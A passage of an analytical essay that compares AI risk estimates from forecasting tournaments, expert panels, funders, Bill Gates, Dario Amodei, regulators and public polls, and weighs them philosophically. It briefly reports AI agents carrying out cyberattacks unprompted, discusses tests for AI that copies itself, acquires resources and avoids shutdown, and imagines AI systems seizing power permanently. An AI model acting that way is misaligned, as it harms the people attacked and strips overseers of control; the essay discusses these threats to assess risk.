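Still, the errors about AI weaken the low estimates of AI risk, which rested partly on the argument that sufficiently advanced AI might not arrive in time. In a follow-up survey, the organisers asked participants to assume that by 2070 there would be AI that could replace human labour cheaply or transform the world as profoundly. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Faster progress is therefore a reason to raise both estimates, but going by the participants' answers, the two groups would still disagree.

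### Why the tournament's figures for 2030 are so much lower

The tournament's AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%, and its superforecasters put it at 0.01%. The Delphi panel's estimate for dangerous capabilities alone, 21.5%, is about 60 times the AI experts' figure and more than 2,000 times the superforecasters' figure.

Much of the difference comes from the threshold for a catastrophe. The tournament's threshold, a tenth of humanity, is about 800 million people, so a disaster that killed 5 million would count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study but not in the tournament. The tournament's definition also excludes a $100 billion loss that killed nobody and the collapse of democracy in a large part of the world.

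The averaging method also affects the comparison, because the Delphi figures are means and the tournament's are medians. In the survey of AI researchers, the median was much lower than the mean. The tournament's forecasts also closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

The way the question was asked may also have contributed. When the tournament's organisers surveyed the public about the risk of extinction, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Asking experts to spread 100 points over five levels may have raised the Delphi figures in a similar way. Specialists with years of thought on the subject are probably less affected by the format, but nobody has tested how much less.

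A comparison with the biosecurity forecasts suggests that few of the catastrophes the Delphi panel had in mind are mass deaths from disease. The biosecurity experts put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, or about 1.5% over five years. The Delphi panel gave 21% to weapons and cyberattacks, with a higher threshold of a million deaths. Its members may have been far more worried about biological weapons, but more likely many were thinking of cyberattacks and other events that cost a great deal of money. Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as a summary of expert beliefs, not as calibrated frequencies. It seems reasonable to read 21.5% as the panel's estimate of the chance of something very bad and costly in which AI plays a part.

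### The World Economic Forum's ranking

For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum, which organises the annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, surveyed more than 1,300 people from business, government, universities, international organisations and civil society. This is a much broader group than people who work on AI risk, who might be expected to rank AI highly. Looking two years ahead, respondents ranked economic conflict between countries first out of 33 risks, misinformation and disinformation second, and "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 30th.

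On the ten-year list, AI rose to fifth place, behind three environmental risks and misinformation, the largest climb of any risk. The respondents therefore took AI seriously but expected its harm to come later, which is a weak reason for delay if prevention has to start early. The survey also listed misinformation, cyber insecurity and unemployment separately, so some of the harm that the Delphi panel attributed to AI would appear under other entries on the Forum's list. The respondents judged how severe each risk would be, with no fixed threshold or probability, so their ranks can't be converted into expected deaths.

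Between them, the three surveys make a case for four other candidates: nuclear war, cyberattacks, power concentration and false information.

### Nuclear war

Nuclear war requires no new technology, since nine countries already have roughly 12,000 warheads between them. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. The tournament's superforecasters estimated a 0.5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030. That was fifty times their estimate for AI, and their estimate for all causes combined was only 0.85%.

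People who expect slow AI progress, or who care most about the next few years, therefore have a good case for putting nuclear war first. The case is weaker for those focused on extinction, because even a very large nuclear war would probably leave survivors. It is also weaker for small donors, if the superforecasters were right to give their extra $10,000 to AI risk.

### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are already common and expensive, and AI agents have begun to carry them out without anyone telling them to, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Criminals also use AI for attacks. A Delphi participant who tests the security of AI projects described toolkits, sold as a service, that write malicious code, find weaknesses and personalise attacks. Cyberattacks hit humanitarian organisations as well as companies. Another participant cited the 2022 attack on the International Committee of the Red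 Cross, which exposed the data of more than 515,000 vulnerable people.

The argument for ranking cyberattacks lower is that their victims usually recover. One participant compared them to earthquakes, which do less lasting damage where people have prepared to rebuild. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. A cyberattack could kill large numbers of people if it shut down hospitals, water or electricity over a wide area for long enough, but nothing on that scale has happened. There is therefore much better evidence that cyberattacks cause frequent, costly harm than that they could cause mass deaths.

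### Power concentration

Power concentration was the Delphi panel's second most common concern and, of the leading risks, the one that precautions reduced least. Saeri and colleagues cite the argument that governments and companies share power partly because they need people's work, spending and consent. Workers can strike and customers can leave, but both threats would be much weaker if AI did the work, and whoever controlled the AI could use the profits to extend their lead. One participant imagined the three largest AI companies selling their data to a government that used it for surveillance.

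Another participant argued that concentration is under way, pointing out that the ten largest companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, made up 38% of its value and that most of them were now AI companies. The participant acknowledged that this might be a bubble. A high share price also does not amount to lasting political dominance. The study's definition of the risk includes "unfair distribution of benefits", so some of the 18% chance of catastrophe must refer to economic inequality rather than anything like a dictatorship. But if a small group did gain permanent control, the harm could last far longer than five years. Saeri and colleagues suggest that "authoritarian lock-in" might be classed with 100 million deaths instead of one million.

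### False information

False information ranked high in two of the surveys, coming second on the Forum's two-year list and fifth by mean severity in the Delphi study. Related categories also took two of the top five places among the Delphi experts' personal concerns. AI can spread falsehoods by accident, as when lawyers file court documents that cite cases a chatbot invented, and people can also use it to deceive. Delphi participants described volunteer programmers struggling with false bug reports written by AI, and search results for a new AI model filled with scam sites posing as the model.

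These examples fall far short of a million deaths. Participants who expected a catastrophe mostly relied on longer chains of events. One argued that a single viral post about a country's trade balance could lead to tariffs worth trillions of dollars, and others pointed to false beliefs during the Covid-19 pandemic. False information may well contribute to such events, but so do many other things, and it is hard to say how much damage AI would add. One participant thought the extra harm was limited because many people already know little about public affairs and believe misleading reports from ordinary news sources. The 12.8% chance of catastrophe, the lowest of the five leading risks, may reflect similar doubts.

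## What do funders, industry leaders, governments and the public put first?

Experts can rank risks in a survey without giving anything up. Donors have to spend money, governments have to pass laws, and company leaders may lose customers or investors by speaking out. Their choices are a different kind of evidence about priorities, though their own interests could also affect how they rank the risks.

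### How 80,000 Hours came to put AI first

80,000 Hours first focused on global health. Todd traces that choice to facts about world income that the founders learned in 2009. About 800 million people live on roughly $1,000 a year, and someone on the US poverty line is about 20 times as rich, so the same money should go about 20 times as far among the poorest. Choosing the best health programmes, such as childhood vaccination, might multiply the effect by another five. Together these would make work on global health about 100 times as effective as work on a typical social problem in a rich country.

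Factory farming looked even bigger, at least to people who count animal suffering. In one campaign, charities spent about $85 million over ten years persuading companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. That kept about a billion hens out of cages, at less than nine cents each.

The founders then began to take into account people who haven't been born yet. If humanity lasts another 100 million years, with one generation per century, a million generations are still to come, and a catastrophe that ended civilisation would prevent all of them. Climate change was an obvious threat to consider, but they judged it unlikely to end civilisation and already far better funded than other threats. They first wrote about pandemics in 2014, because major ones arise every few decades and few people were preparing for the next one.

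AI moved to the top in 2016, when a program mastered the board game Go much sooner than expected and many researchers began to predict human-level AI within their lifetimes. Todd argues that AI risks could kill everyone yet receive less than 1% as much money as global health, so work on them might be another 100 times as effective.

Multiplying the two factors makes work on AI 10,000 times as effective as work on a typical American social problem. But 80,000 Hours estimates only 100 to 1,000 times for the most pressing problems on its list, which is at least ten times lower. The evidence also gets weaker with each step. Randomised trials measure what vaccines achieve, and campaigners can count the hens they help, but the last factor of 100 depends on arguments about AI systems that nobody has built yet. Someone who prefers proven results could reasonably choose global health.

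In April 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn as wide a range of tasks as a person can. Its *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* explains the changes to the list that followed in June. The staff added AI-enabled power grabs near the top and made nuclear weapons part of a broader entry on conflict between great powers. They also removed general-purpose work, such as improving how institutions make decisions, because it was hard to compare with specific problems.

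The list, which Small Wars Journal (2026) reproduced in January, now begins with power-seeking AI systems, extreme power concentration and engineered pandemics, in that order. Newer problems that advanced AI could create, such as the moral status of digital minds, come next, followed by great power conflict, factory farming, wild animal suffering, global health and climate change.

Todd calls the top three "nearly tied", so their exact order matters little. Power concentration ranks where it does partly because it is neglected. Todd counts only tens of people working on it directly, but about 1,000 on AI alignment and control. If the number is 30, one more person would increase the workforce by 3.3%, compared with 0.1% for alignment and control.

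Job loss isn't on the main list. Todd thinks AI could have "much wilder" effects long before large numbers of people are out of work. AI could automate its own research inside a few data centres while most people's jobs stayed the same. He treats job loss mainly as a career-advice question about which skills will stay valuable. The nearest entry on the list is gradual disempowerment, in which competition pushes people to hand control to AI bit by bit.

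80,000 Hours thinks AI and pandemics would plausibly still come first even for someone who cared only about people alive today, if they expected transformative AI as soon as 2030. Someone who rejected that expectation, and gave no special weight to future generations, catastrophic risks or animals, might put global health first.

Readers also have reasons to be wary of the list. 80,000 Hours no longer actively investigates problems unrelated to AI, and it expects its views on them to go out of date. It also draws on research and advice from Coefficient Giving, which has been one of its largest donors, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between independent organisations.

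### What funders spend

AI safety receives much less money than most competing problems. A chart by 80,000 Hours puts yearly spending at about $1 billion for AI alignment and control, $10 billion for catastrophic pandemics and $100 billion for climate change. The $1 billion is about three times the rough estimate of $300 million for 1,000 staff, which left out the cost of computing power.

The tenfold spending gap between pandemics and AI depends on what counts as pandemic spending. 80,000 Hours says in its current list that preventing engineered pandemics receives only $1–2 billion a year.

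| Budget | Yearly spending | Increase from an extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment and control | $1 billion | 0.1% |
| Catastrophic pandemics | $10 billion | 0.01% |
| Engineered pandemics only | $1–2 billion | 0.05–0.1% |

Under the narrower definition, AI safety is at most twice as neglected as pandemic prevention, and may be no more neglected. A donor who chose AI over pandemics would then have to justify that choice mainly by the size of the danger or the chance of reducing it.

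Coefficient Giving has given hundreds of millions of dollars to both AI safety and biosecurity since the mid-2010s, making it one of the largest private donors in each field. The two fields address the two leading risks on 80,000 Hours' list.

Spending on economic disruption is harder to compare. The United States spends about $1.7 trillion a year on welfare, 1,700 times the world's spending on AI alignment and control, but most of that money supports people whose difficulties have nothing to do with AI. The spending is evidence that a support system exists, but not that it could cope with a sudden rise in unemployment. According to Amodei, Anthropic has promised "substantial financial backing" for two policy proposals, one on testing AI models and the other on job displacement.

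### Bill Gates: jobs and misuse

In his annual letter of January 2026, Bill Gates named misuse by people with bad intentions and disruption of the job market as the two main challenges from AI. *Bill Gates says AI could be used as a bioterrorism weapon* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Gates considered an AI-assisted biological attack a greater risk than a natural pandemic. He also expected AI's effect on jobs to grow over the next five years and wanted governments to use 2026 to prepare.

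Gates's warnings became more urgent in August. In *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (2026), an essay on his website, he asked how to stop AI from widening the divide between rich and poor, and how to protect people who lose their livelihoods or their sense of control over their future. He wrote that answering these questions and acting on the answers "should be the world's top ...".

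That phrase puts managing the effects of AI ahead of other world problems, but it doesn't put loss of control ahead of job loss. The questions leading up to it are mostly about fairness and work. *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks* (Pringle, 2026) summarised the essay's three main risks as vanishing jobs, emboldened criminals and harm to children's development.

But Gates has become more worried about loss of control. He told GeekWire, a technology news site, that he used to expect it to become a problem only "many years from now" but was no longer convinced. In Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026), he said the risks to cybersecurity, biology, human relationships and control of AI were all "flashing either yellow or red".

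Gates gives job loss so much weight because he expects it to last, unlike the unemployment of the Great Depression, which reached roughly 25% in the United States in 1933. He acknowledges that AI may not push unemployment that high. At a rate of 25% today, about 43 million Americans would be out of work, six times the present number.

In December Gates asked the incoming Congress to make AI its top priority (Gates, *My open letter to Congress about AI*). *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan* (Marsano, 2026) lists the letter's seven steps in order, though Gates doesn't present the order as a ranking of dangers. The first three steps concern the government's own use and coordination of AI. The fourth is preparing for job losses, the fifth is regulating powerful models, the sixth is protecting children, and the seventh is defending against cyberattacks and biological threats.

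In the letter, Gates also argues for acting on job loss now. He concedes that the effect is still relatively small, but warns that "if you wait until the effect is much larger, it will be too late". His warning is more convincing for new taxes and retraining schemes than for cash support, which Washington can provide quickly. Gates himself cites the trillions of dollars it mobilised during Covid-19.

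His strictest demand, on biology, is for compulsory monitoring of every AI model that can design new molecules, including free ones. He told GeekWire that the rule must stop companies from copying a model elsewhere and removing the monitoring. For jobs, he proposes taxes and a "Human Reserved" category of work, both of which would leave most uses of AI legal. He seems to think AI will almost certainly disrupt work, and that a biological attack is less certain but calls for tighter control.

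Gates made his fortune at Microsoft, whose board he left in 2020. The company is now competing to sell AI to businesses that could use it to replace staff. In a New York Times interview that appears in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), he said he is no longer driven by the profit incentives of running a company, but conceded that his wealth and business history might make him a flawed messenger. A tax on AI use would hurt Microsoft, so his proposals don't obviously serve his old company.

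Gates's philanthropy has different priorities from his essay and puts global health first. The Gates Foundation gave away more than $100 billion in its first 25 years and plans to give twice that over the next two decades, or about $10 billion a year. A tenth of that annual amount would double the world's spending on AI alignment and control. But the AI work that GeekWire describes at the foundation aims to spread AI's benefits, for example by making models work as well in African languages as in English. Gates may see no contradiction, since he thinks governments should lead on AI's dangers and his foundation has long experience in global health.

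### Dario Amodei: four dangers to test for

In his June 2026 policy essay, Amodei separated job loss from the dangers that he thinks should keep an AI model off the market. He wants independent evaluators to test every model above a certain level of computing power for four things:

- help with cyberattacks
- help with biological weapons
- loss of control
- automated AI research that could accelerate the other three

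The government could block a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. To prevent political favouritism, it could use this power only for those four dangers.

Amodei ranks these risks by timing more than by size. He thinks cyber risks have already arrived, biological risks "may soon follow", and serious risks from AI acting on its own "may not be far behind". He also says severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers have a strong advantage and a catastrophe could be far worse. A regulator who followed this reasoning would put the most effort today into cyberattacks while preparing for biological attacks.

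The essay discusses job loss in its section on economics and taxes, where Amodei calls for support for displaced workers and better official data on them. Keeping it separate makes practical sense because laboratory tests can show whether a model gives dangerous advice about viruses, but not how many accountants employers will dismiss. Replacing accountants is also what customers pay for such a model to do, so it wouldn't count as a failure in a safety test.

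The separation also suits Anthropic. It earns money when customers use AI for work, so a rule that blocked models for displacing workers would threaten its main business. A testing rule would burden Anthropic too, but it would equally burden its leading rivals, and a company known for safety might find the tests easier to pass. Amodei also supports tighter limits on exporting advanced chips to China, which would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors.

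These interests don't prove him wrong. Public warnings about unemployment are poor advertising for a company that sells automation, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that his warnings have put him at odds with the White House and much of the industry. Gates, who doesn't run an AI company, also wants compulsory testing, and their agreement on this is stronger evidence than either man's ranking of the risks.

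### What governments regulate

Laws are an imperfect guide to governments' priorities, because some risks are easier to regulate than others. Governments can order a company to test a model much more easily than they can order employers to keep paying people for work that a machine does more cheaply.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. Regulators can fine developers who don't comply. Companies can sign a code of practice to help show that they follow the rules, and signatories must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The list leaves out job loss, and three of its four risks are close to Amodei's.

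In the United States, federal testing of AI models is formally voluntary. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 asks companies to let the government test their strongest models up to 30 days before release. According to GeekWire, the order specifically rules out making this a licensing requirement. Amodei welcomed it as a small step forward. Gates asked what would happen if a model crossed a threshold, and said "the whole thing seems so empty to me". The administration has made staying ahead of China in AI a central aim, which gives it a reason to avoid rules that might slow American companies.

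California, New York and Illinois have gone further, passing laws that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report critical incidents. California's law covers catastrophes that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, including through biological weapons or a model that evades its developer's control. The threshold of 50 is far below the million deaths in the Delphi study, so "catastrophic" means something very different in each. These laws mainly make companies' practices public, and Amodei, whose company supported them, now considers that insufficient.

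The UK's 2025 *National Risk Register* gives a pandemic a 5–25% chance of occurring within five years and the highest grade for impact. That estimate covers natural outbreaks, so it is of little use for judging the risk of bioterrorism. The register covers emergencies, and officials assess AI separately as a "chronic" risk, one that builds up over time. Mass unemployment has no entry, but that doesn't mean ministers think it unimportant, since a register of sudden events would leave out even a large loss of jobs if it happened slowly.

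The second version of China's official *AI Safety Governance Framework*, from September 2025, covers all three main candidates: loss of control, help with biological and other weapons, and disruption to employment. But the framework is guidance, and China's binding AI rules concentrate on what chatbots may tell the public and on labelling AI-generated material. The Communist Party's interest in controlling information and keeping social order helps explain that emphasis.

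| Candidate | Binding rules aimed at advanced AI | Other binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | EU duty to assess and reduce the risk; disclosure laws in some US states | Few |
| Bioterrorism | The same EU and state laws | International ban on biological weapons; criminal law; controls on dangerous pathogens |
| Job loss | None that limits it directly in the EU or US laws above | General employment law and unemployment insurance |

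Bioterrorism therefore has by far the most binding rules, partly because it is an older concern. The treaty banning biological weapons came into force in 1975, decades before there was any need for laws on AI agents. Governments can also agree on rules against bioterrorism easily because hardly anyone profits from it, whereas AI rules restrict companies that employ voters, pay taxes and make products governments hope to benefit from.

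### What the public worries about

The wording of a survey question affects how many Americans say they are worried about AI, but all five surveys compared in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) found more negative views than positive ones. In a Pew survey, 52% were "more concerned than excited", 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. A survey without a middle answer would force that 37% to choose a side. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI is developing "too fast" (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

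It is harder to tell which harm worries people most. In September, 73% of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said that Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. The Delphi experts likewise most often chose weapons and cyberattacks as a personal concern. Quinnipiac also found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, though people can support such standards for many reasons, including concerns about fraud and privacy.

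Job replacement was the main fear in another poll, an August survey covered in TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life*. Far fewer people fear for their own jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports Gallup data showing that only 27% of American workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. In the Pew survey mentioned earlier, 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The two polls asked different groups about different periods, but many people evidently expect AI to take other people's jobs rather than their own. Pressure on politicians could rise quickly if they started to worry about their own jobs.

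Views also differ by party. In an Economist/YouGov poll from 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans (YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026)). Some of that gap may reflect differing trust in the people overseeing the technology, since the president is a Republican.

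In 2026, Chapman University's yearly survey of American fears found that people were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of cyberterrorism, climate change or not having enough money for the future, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). Fear of AI also ranked above fear of a loved one becoming seriously ill or dying (Tangermann, *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI*, 2026).

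Those results don't mean that voters would put AI ahead of prices or health care. Respondents to the Chapman survey rated their fear of each thing separately, so they didn't have to choose between them. Fearing something also isn't the same as wanting the government to act on it first. A parent who fears AI more than a medical bill might still vote for the candidate who promises cheaper medicine.

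The same distinction applies to a 2023 statement signed by hundreds of AI scientists and the heads of three leading AI companies. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A signatory could rank AI below both of the others without contradicting the statement. Similarly, if ten voters all considered prices, health care and AI to be priorities, in that order, all ten would tell a pollster that AI was a priority, but none would name it as the top one.

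## Why do informed people still disagree?

Some members of the public rank technology risks differently because few people have time to study them. But specialists disagree just as widely. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, considers it effectively zero, according to Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*

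Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into chains of premises, then looked for the points where optimists and pessimists contradict each other. On extinction, about two-thirds of the basic disagreements concerned forecasts or cause and effect, and 11% concerned values. On jobs, 86% concerned forecasts or cause and effect, and 7% concerned values.

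LeCun and Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how likely people are to make AI safe through trial and error. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and people to find countermeasures, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy thinks that record is no guide, because people can't recover from extinction and try again. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will spread and whether the labour market will adjust without help. They also disagree about values. Dalio thinks a change that benefits people on average can still be an emergency because of those it hurts.

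Most of these speakers were discussing how dangerous AI is. Ranking dangers also requires weighing one kind of harm against another, so these percentages probably understate how much a ranking depends on values.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI

The most thorough study of why people's probabilities differ is an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out what divides them. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023, and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The institute wanted to answer critics of its 2022 tournament. For example, Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI and extinction before.

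The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. It also recruited 11 worried participants, mostly AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the typical worried participant. Both groups read background material, argued on an online forum and met in pairs by video every two weeks, where each person had to summarise the other's view.

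A sceptical group and a worried group forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them credited the attention that governments and the public had started to pay to AI after the release of GPT-4. The final medians still differed by a factor of more than 160, even though each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

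The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. They and the organisers proposed about 250. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic's estimate and a typical worried participant's by only about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

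The effect is so small partly because forecasters' estimates already reflect the answer they expect. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a worried participant who starts with an estimate of 25% and thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the estimate falls sharply, to 6.2%. But the participant sees an 80% chance that it won't happen, in which case the estimate rises only to 29.7%.

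The groups' larger disagreements were about the long run: how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities, though often debated, explained little of their disagreement.

More general habits of thought lay behind these disagreements. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group reasoned from the fate of large mammals on most continents, which often died out after a more intelligent species arrived. Both starting points have weaknesses. Slow change has been a poor guide to AI in particular, and the comparison with large mammals leaves out that people build and train AI systems and decide when to switch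 them on.

### What newer forecasts add

AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic.

Newer figures again suggest that faster progress wouldn't close the gap. In a survey from May and June 2026, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Their median was 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. That is a fivefold difference, while the two groups in the 2023 study ended more than 160-fold apart. (The newer survey used other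 people and a lower threshold, so the comparison is rough.)

The same survey asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave this a 70% chance and experts 62%, so superforecasters aren't generally relaxed about AI. Participants disagreed more about whether the harm would grow enough to kill hundreds of millions of people. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act before then.

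The Forecasting Research Institute now also collects forecasts from AI models. In its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the median forecast from four leading models was a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050, compared with 2% from human experts. These figures deserve some attention because an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026. But the models have learned from what people write about AI, and success on questions that can be scored soon is weak evidence of accuracy about 2050. Their estimates also varied, from 1.5% to 7.5%.

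A single percentage can hide how little anyone knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. You know that one side has a star and that three others might. You could reasonably answer 1/6 if asked how confident you are that a star will come up, but 4/6 if asked whether one could. Two forecasters with the same evidence about AI might likewise give very different numbers if one counts only dangers that someone has demonstrated and the other also counts those that nobody has ruled out.

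### How far ahead to look, and what to count

Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines what happens in the world. The median answer was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics. Someone who believes the later date has little reason to rank loss of control as the most pressing risk today, since researchers would have four centuries to work on it.

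But the sceptics also saw a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. On their view, AI could take over much of today's paid work long before it threatened human survival. So someone can coherently rank job loss above loss of control without doubting how capable AI will become.

The two groups almost agreed when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including a halving of the population and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. The worried group's median estimate was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. The organisers changed the period and the list of harms together, so it isn't clear which change brought the groups closer.

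Definitions can change risk estimates even when nobody becomes more or less worried. Suppose AI systems seize power permanently, the economy booms, and a few million people live on without any say in their future. Many people would call that an existential catastrophe, but it wouldn't meet the study's definition. One worried participant lowered an estimate after deciding that a takeover was more likely but a catastrophe under that definition was less likely.

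The boundary between AI risk and other risks is also unclear. Experts in the 2026 survey attributed about two-thirds of this century's catastrophic risk to AI if it progresses rapidly, and about 30% if progress is slow. Some thought AI would play a part in almost any catastrophe, while others saw the main non-AI dangers as substantial in their own right. Two people could classify the same chatbot-assisted attack differently, one as AI risk and the other as bioterrorism, and rank those risks differently, yet support the same law on DNA screening.

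### A comparison of expected deaths

Even people who accept the same numbers can rank the risks differently. The table spreads the 2022 tournament's median estimates for extinction from AI evenly over the 78 years to 2100, with 8 billion people at risk.

| Risk | Chance per year | Harm if it happens | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI (experts: 3% by 2100) | 0.04% | 8 billion deaths | 3 million |
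| Extinction from AI (superforecasters: 0.38% by 2100) | 0.005% | 8 billion deaths | 400,000 |
| Job loss | taken as certain | 10 million people out of work for a year | equivalent to 29,000 |
| Human-caused epidemic | 1.5% | 1.4 million deaths | 21,000 |

AI ranks first by a wide margin, even using the superforecasters' estimate. The sceptics' final median of 0.12% in the 2023 study would mean about 125,000 expected deaths a year if the catastrophe killed almost everyone. AI would fall below job loss only if the risk of extinction by 2100 were less than about 0.03%. Some people think it is that low. The lowest final estimate among the sceptics was 0.0001%, or about 100 expected deaths a year.

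The order of the other two risks is much less certain. The epidemic figure multiplies the 1.5% chance the biosecurity experts gave for a world where AI matched top virologists by the deaths per epidemic that Righetti's results imply. Using the later panel's 0.3% instead would reduce the expected deaths to about 4,200.

The figure for job loss depends on the life-satisfaction conversion and on the assumption that 10 million jobs will certainly be lost. If the chance of that loss were 50%, job loss would rank below epidemics.

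### Do people who may never be born count?

The table counts only people alive today. 80,000 Hours compares a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone, following an argument the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit thought the difference between those two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%.

A war that killed 99% of the world's 8 billion people would leave 80 million survivors, whose descendants could rebuild. Killing those 80 million as well would prevent every later generation. If humanity could otherwise have lasted another million generations of 8 billion people each, every one of those final deaths would also prevent 100 million future lives. On the same assumption, the experts' figure for AI would rise from 3 million expected deaths a year to about 3 trillion lives lost. The figures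 for job loss and a typical epidemic would hardly change, because later generations would still be born.

Some philosophers reply that only people who will exist whatever we do count morally. Nobody suffers by not being born, they say, so extinction is terrible because of what it does to the people it kills. This view matches what most of us believe about having children, that a couple who decide against it haven't wronged the child they might have had.

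However, the view conflicts with a common judgment about miserable lives. If a couple know that any child they have will live for a few days in agony, most people think they should not conceive one, even though that child wouldn't otherwise exist. Defenders usually answer that a bad life counts against creating someone but a good life doesn't count in favour, and they then have to explain the difference. AI comes first in the table even when only present people count, so this dispute doesn't change its rank.

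The philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future people count, but challenges the size of the stakes. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), Thorstad points out that humanity reaches the distant future only if it survives every century on the way. In the simplest version of the argument, every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then:

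v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth 4 centuries on average (0.8 ÷ 0.2). Removing all of this century's risk, but none of the later risk, raises that to 5. If the risk is 1% per century, doing the same raises the value from 99 centuries to 100. The gain is one century's worth of life in both cases, so a higher risk doesn't make it larger. That is still an enormous benefit, but it is far less than a million generations.

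People who believe in astronomical stakes can avoid this conclusion if the present danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one, humanity can expect about 10,000 more centuries once it survives this one, so removing the 20% risk gains 2,000 centuries. Some people expect such a drop because a well-behaved superintelligence could protect humanity from other dangers. Thorstad doubts there is good enough reason to expect it. The dispute is then about a forecast for distant centuries rather than about values, and there is hardly any evidence for such a forecast.

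Counting future people widens AI's lead in either case, but by very different amounts. If the risk stays at 20% per century, the loss from extinction would be about five generations, including the present one, which would raise the experts' 3 million to 15 million.

### Should a tiny chance of enormous harm decide everything?

Large stakes can make very small probabilities dominate a decision. Suppose $1 million for AI safety has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction, while a health charity could use the same money to save 200 lives for certain. If only people alive today count, the AI safety grant saves 8 lives on average, so the charity is better. If a million future generations count too, the grant saves 8 million lives on average. An estimate that nobody can check would then outweigh saving 200 people for certain, a problem philosophers call fanaticism.

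People who work on AI safety often reply that a 3% risk isn't tiny. That is a good answer for governments, which can act on the whole risk, but it is less helpful to a single donor, whose own chance of preventing extinction may be minute even if the danger is large. Still, one vote almost never decides an election either, and that isn't usually a convincing reason for everyone not to vote.

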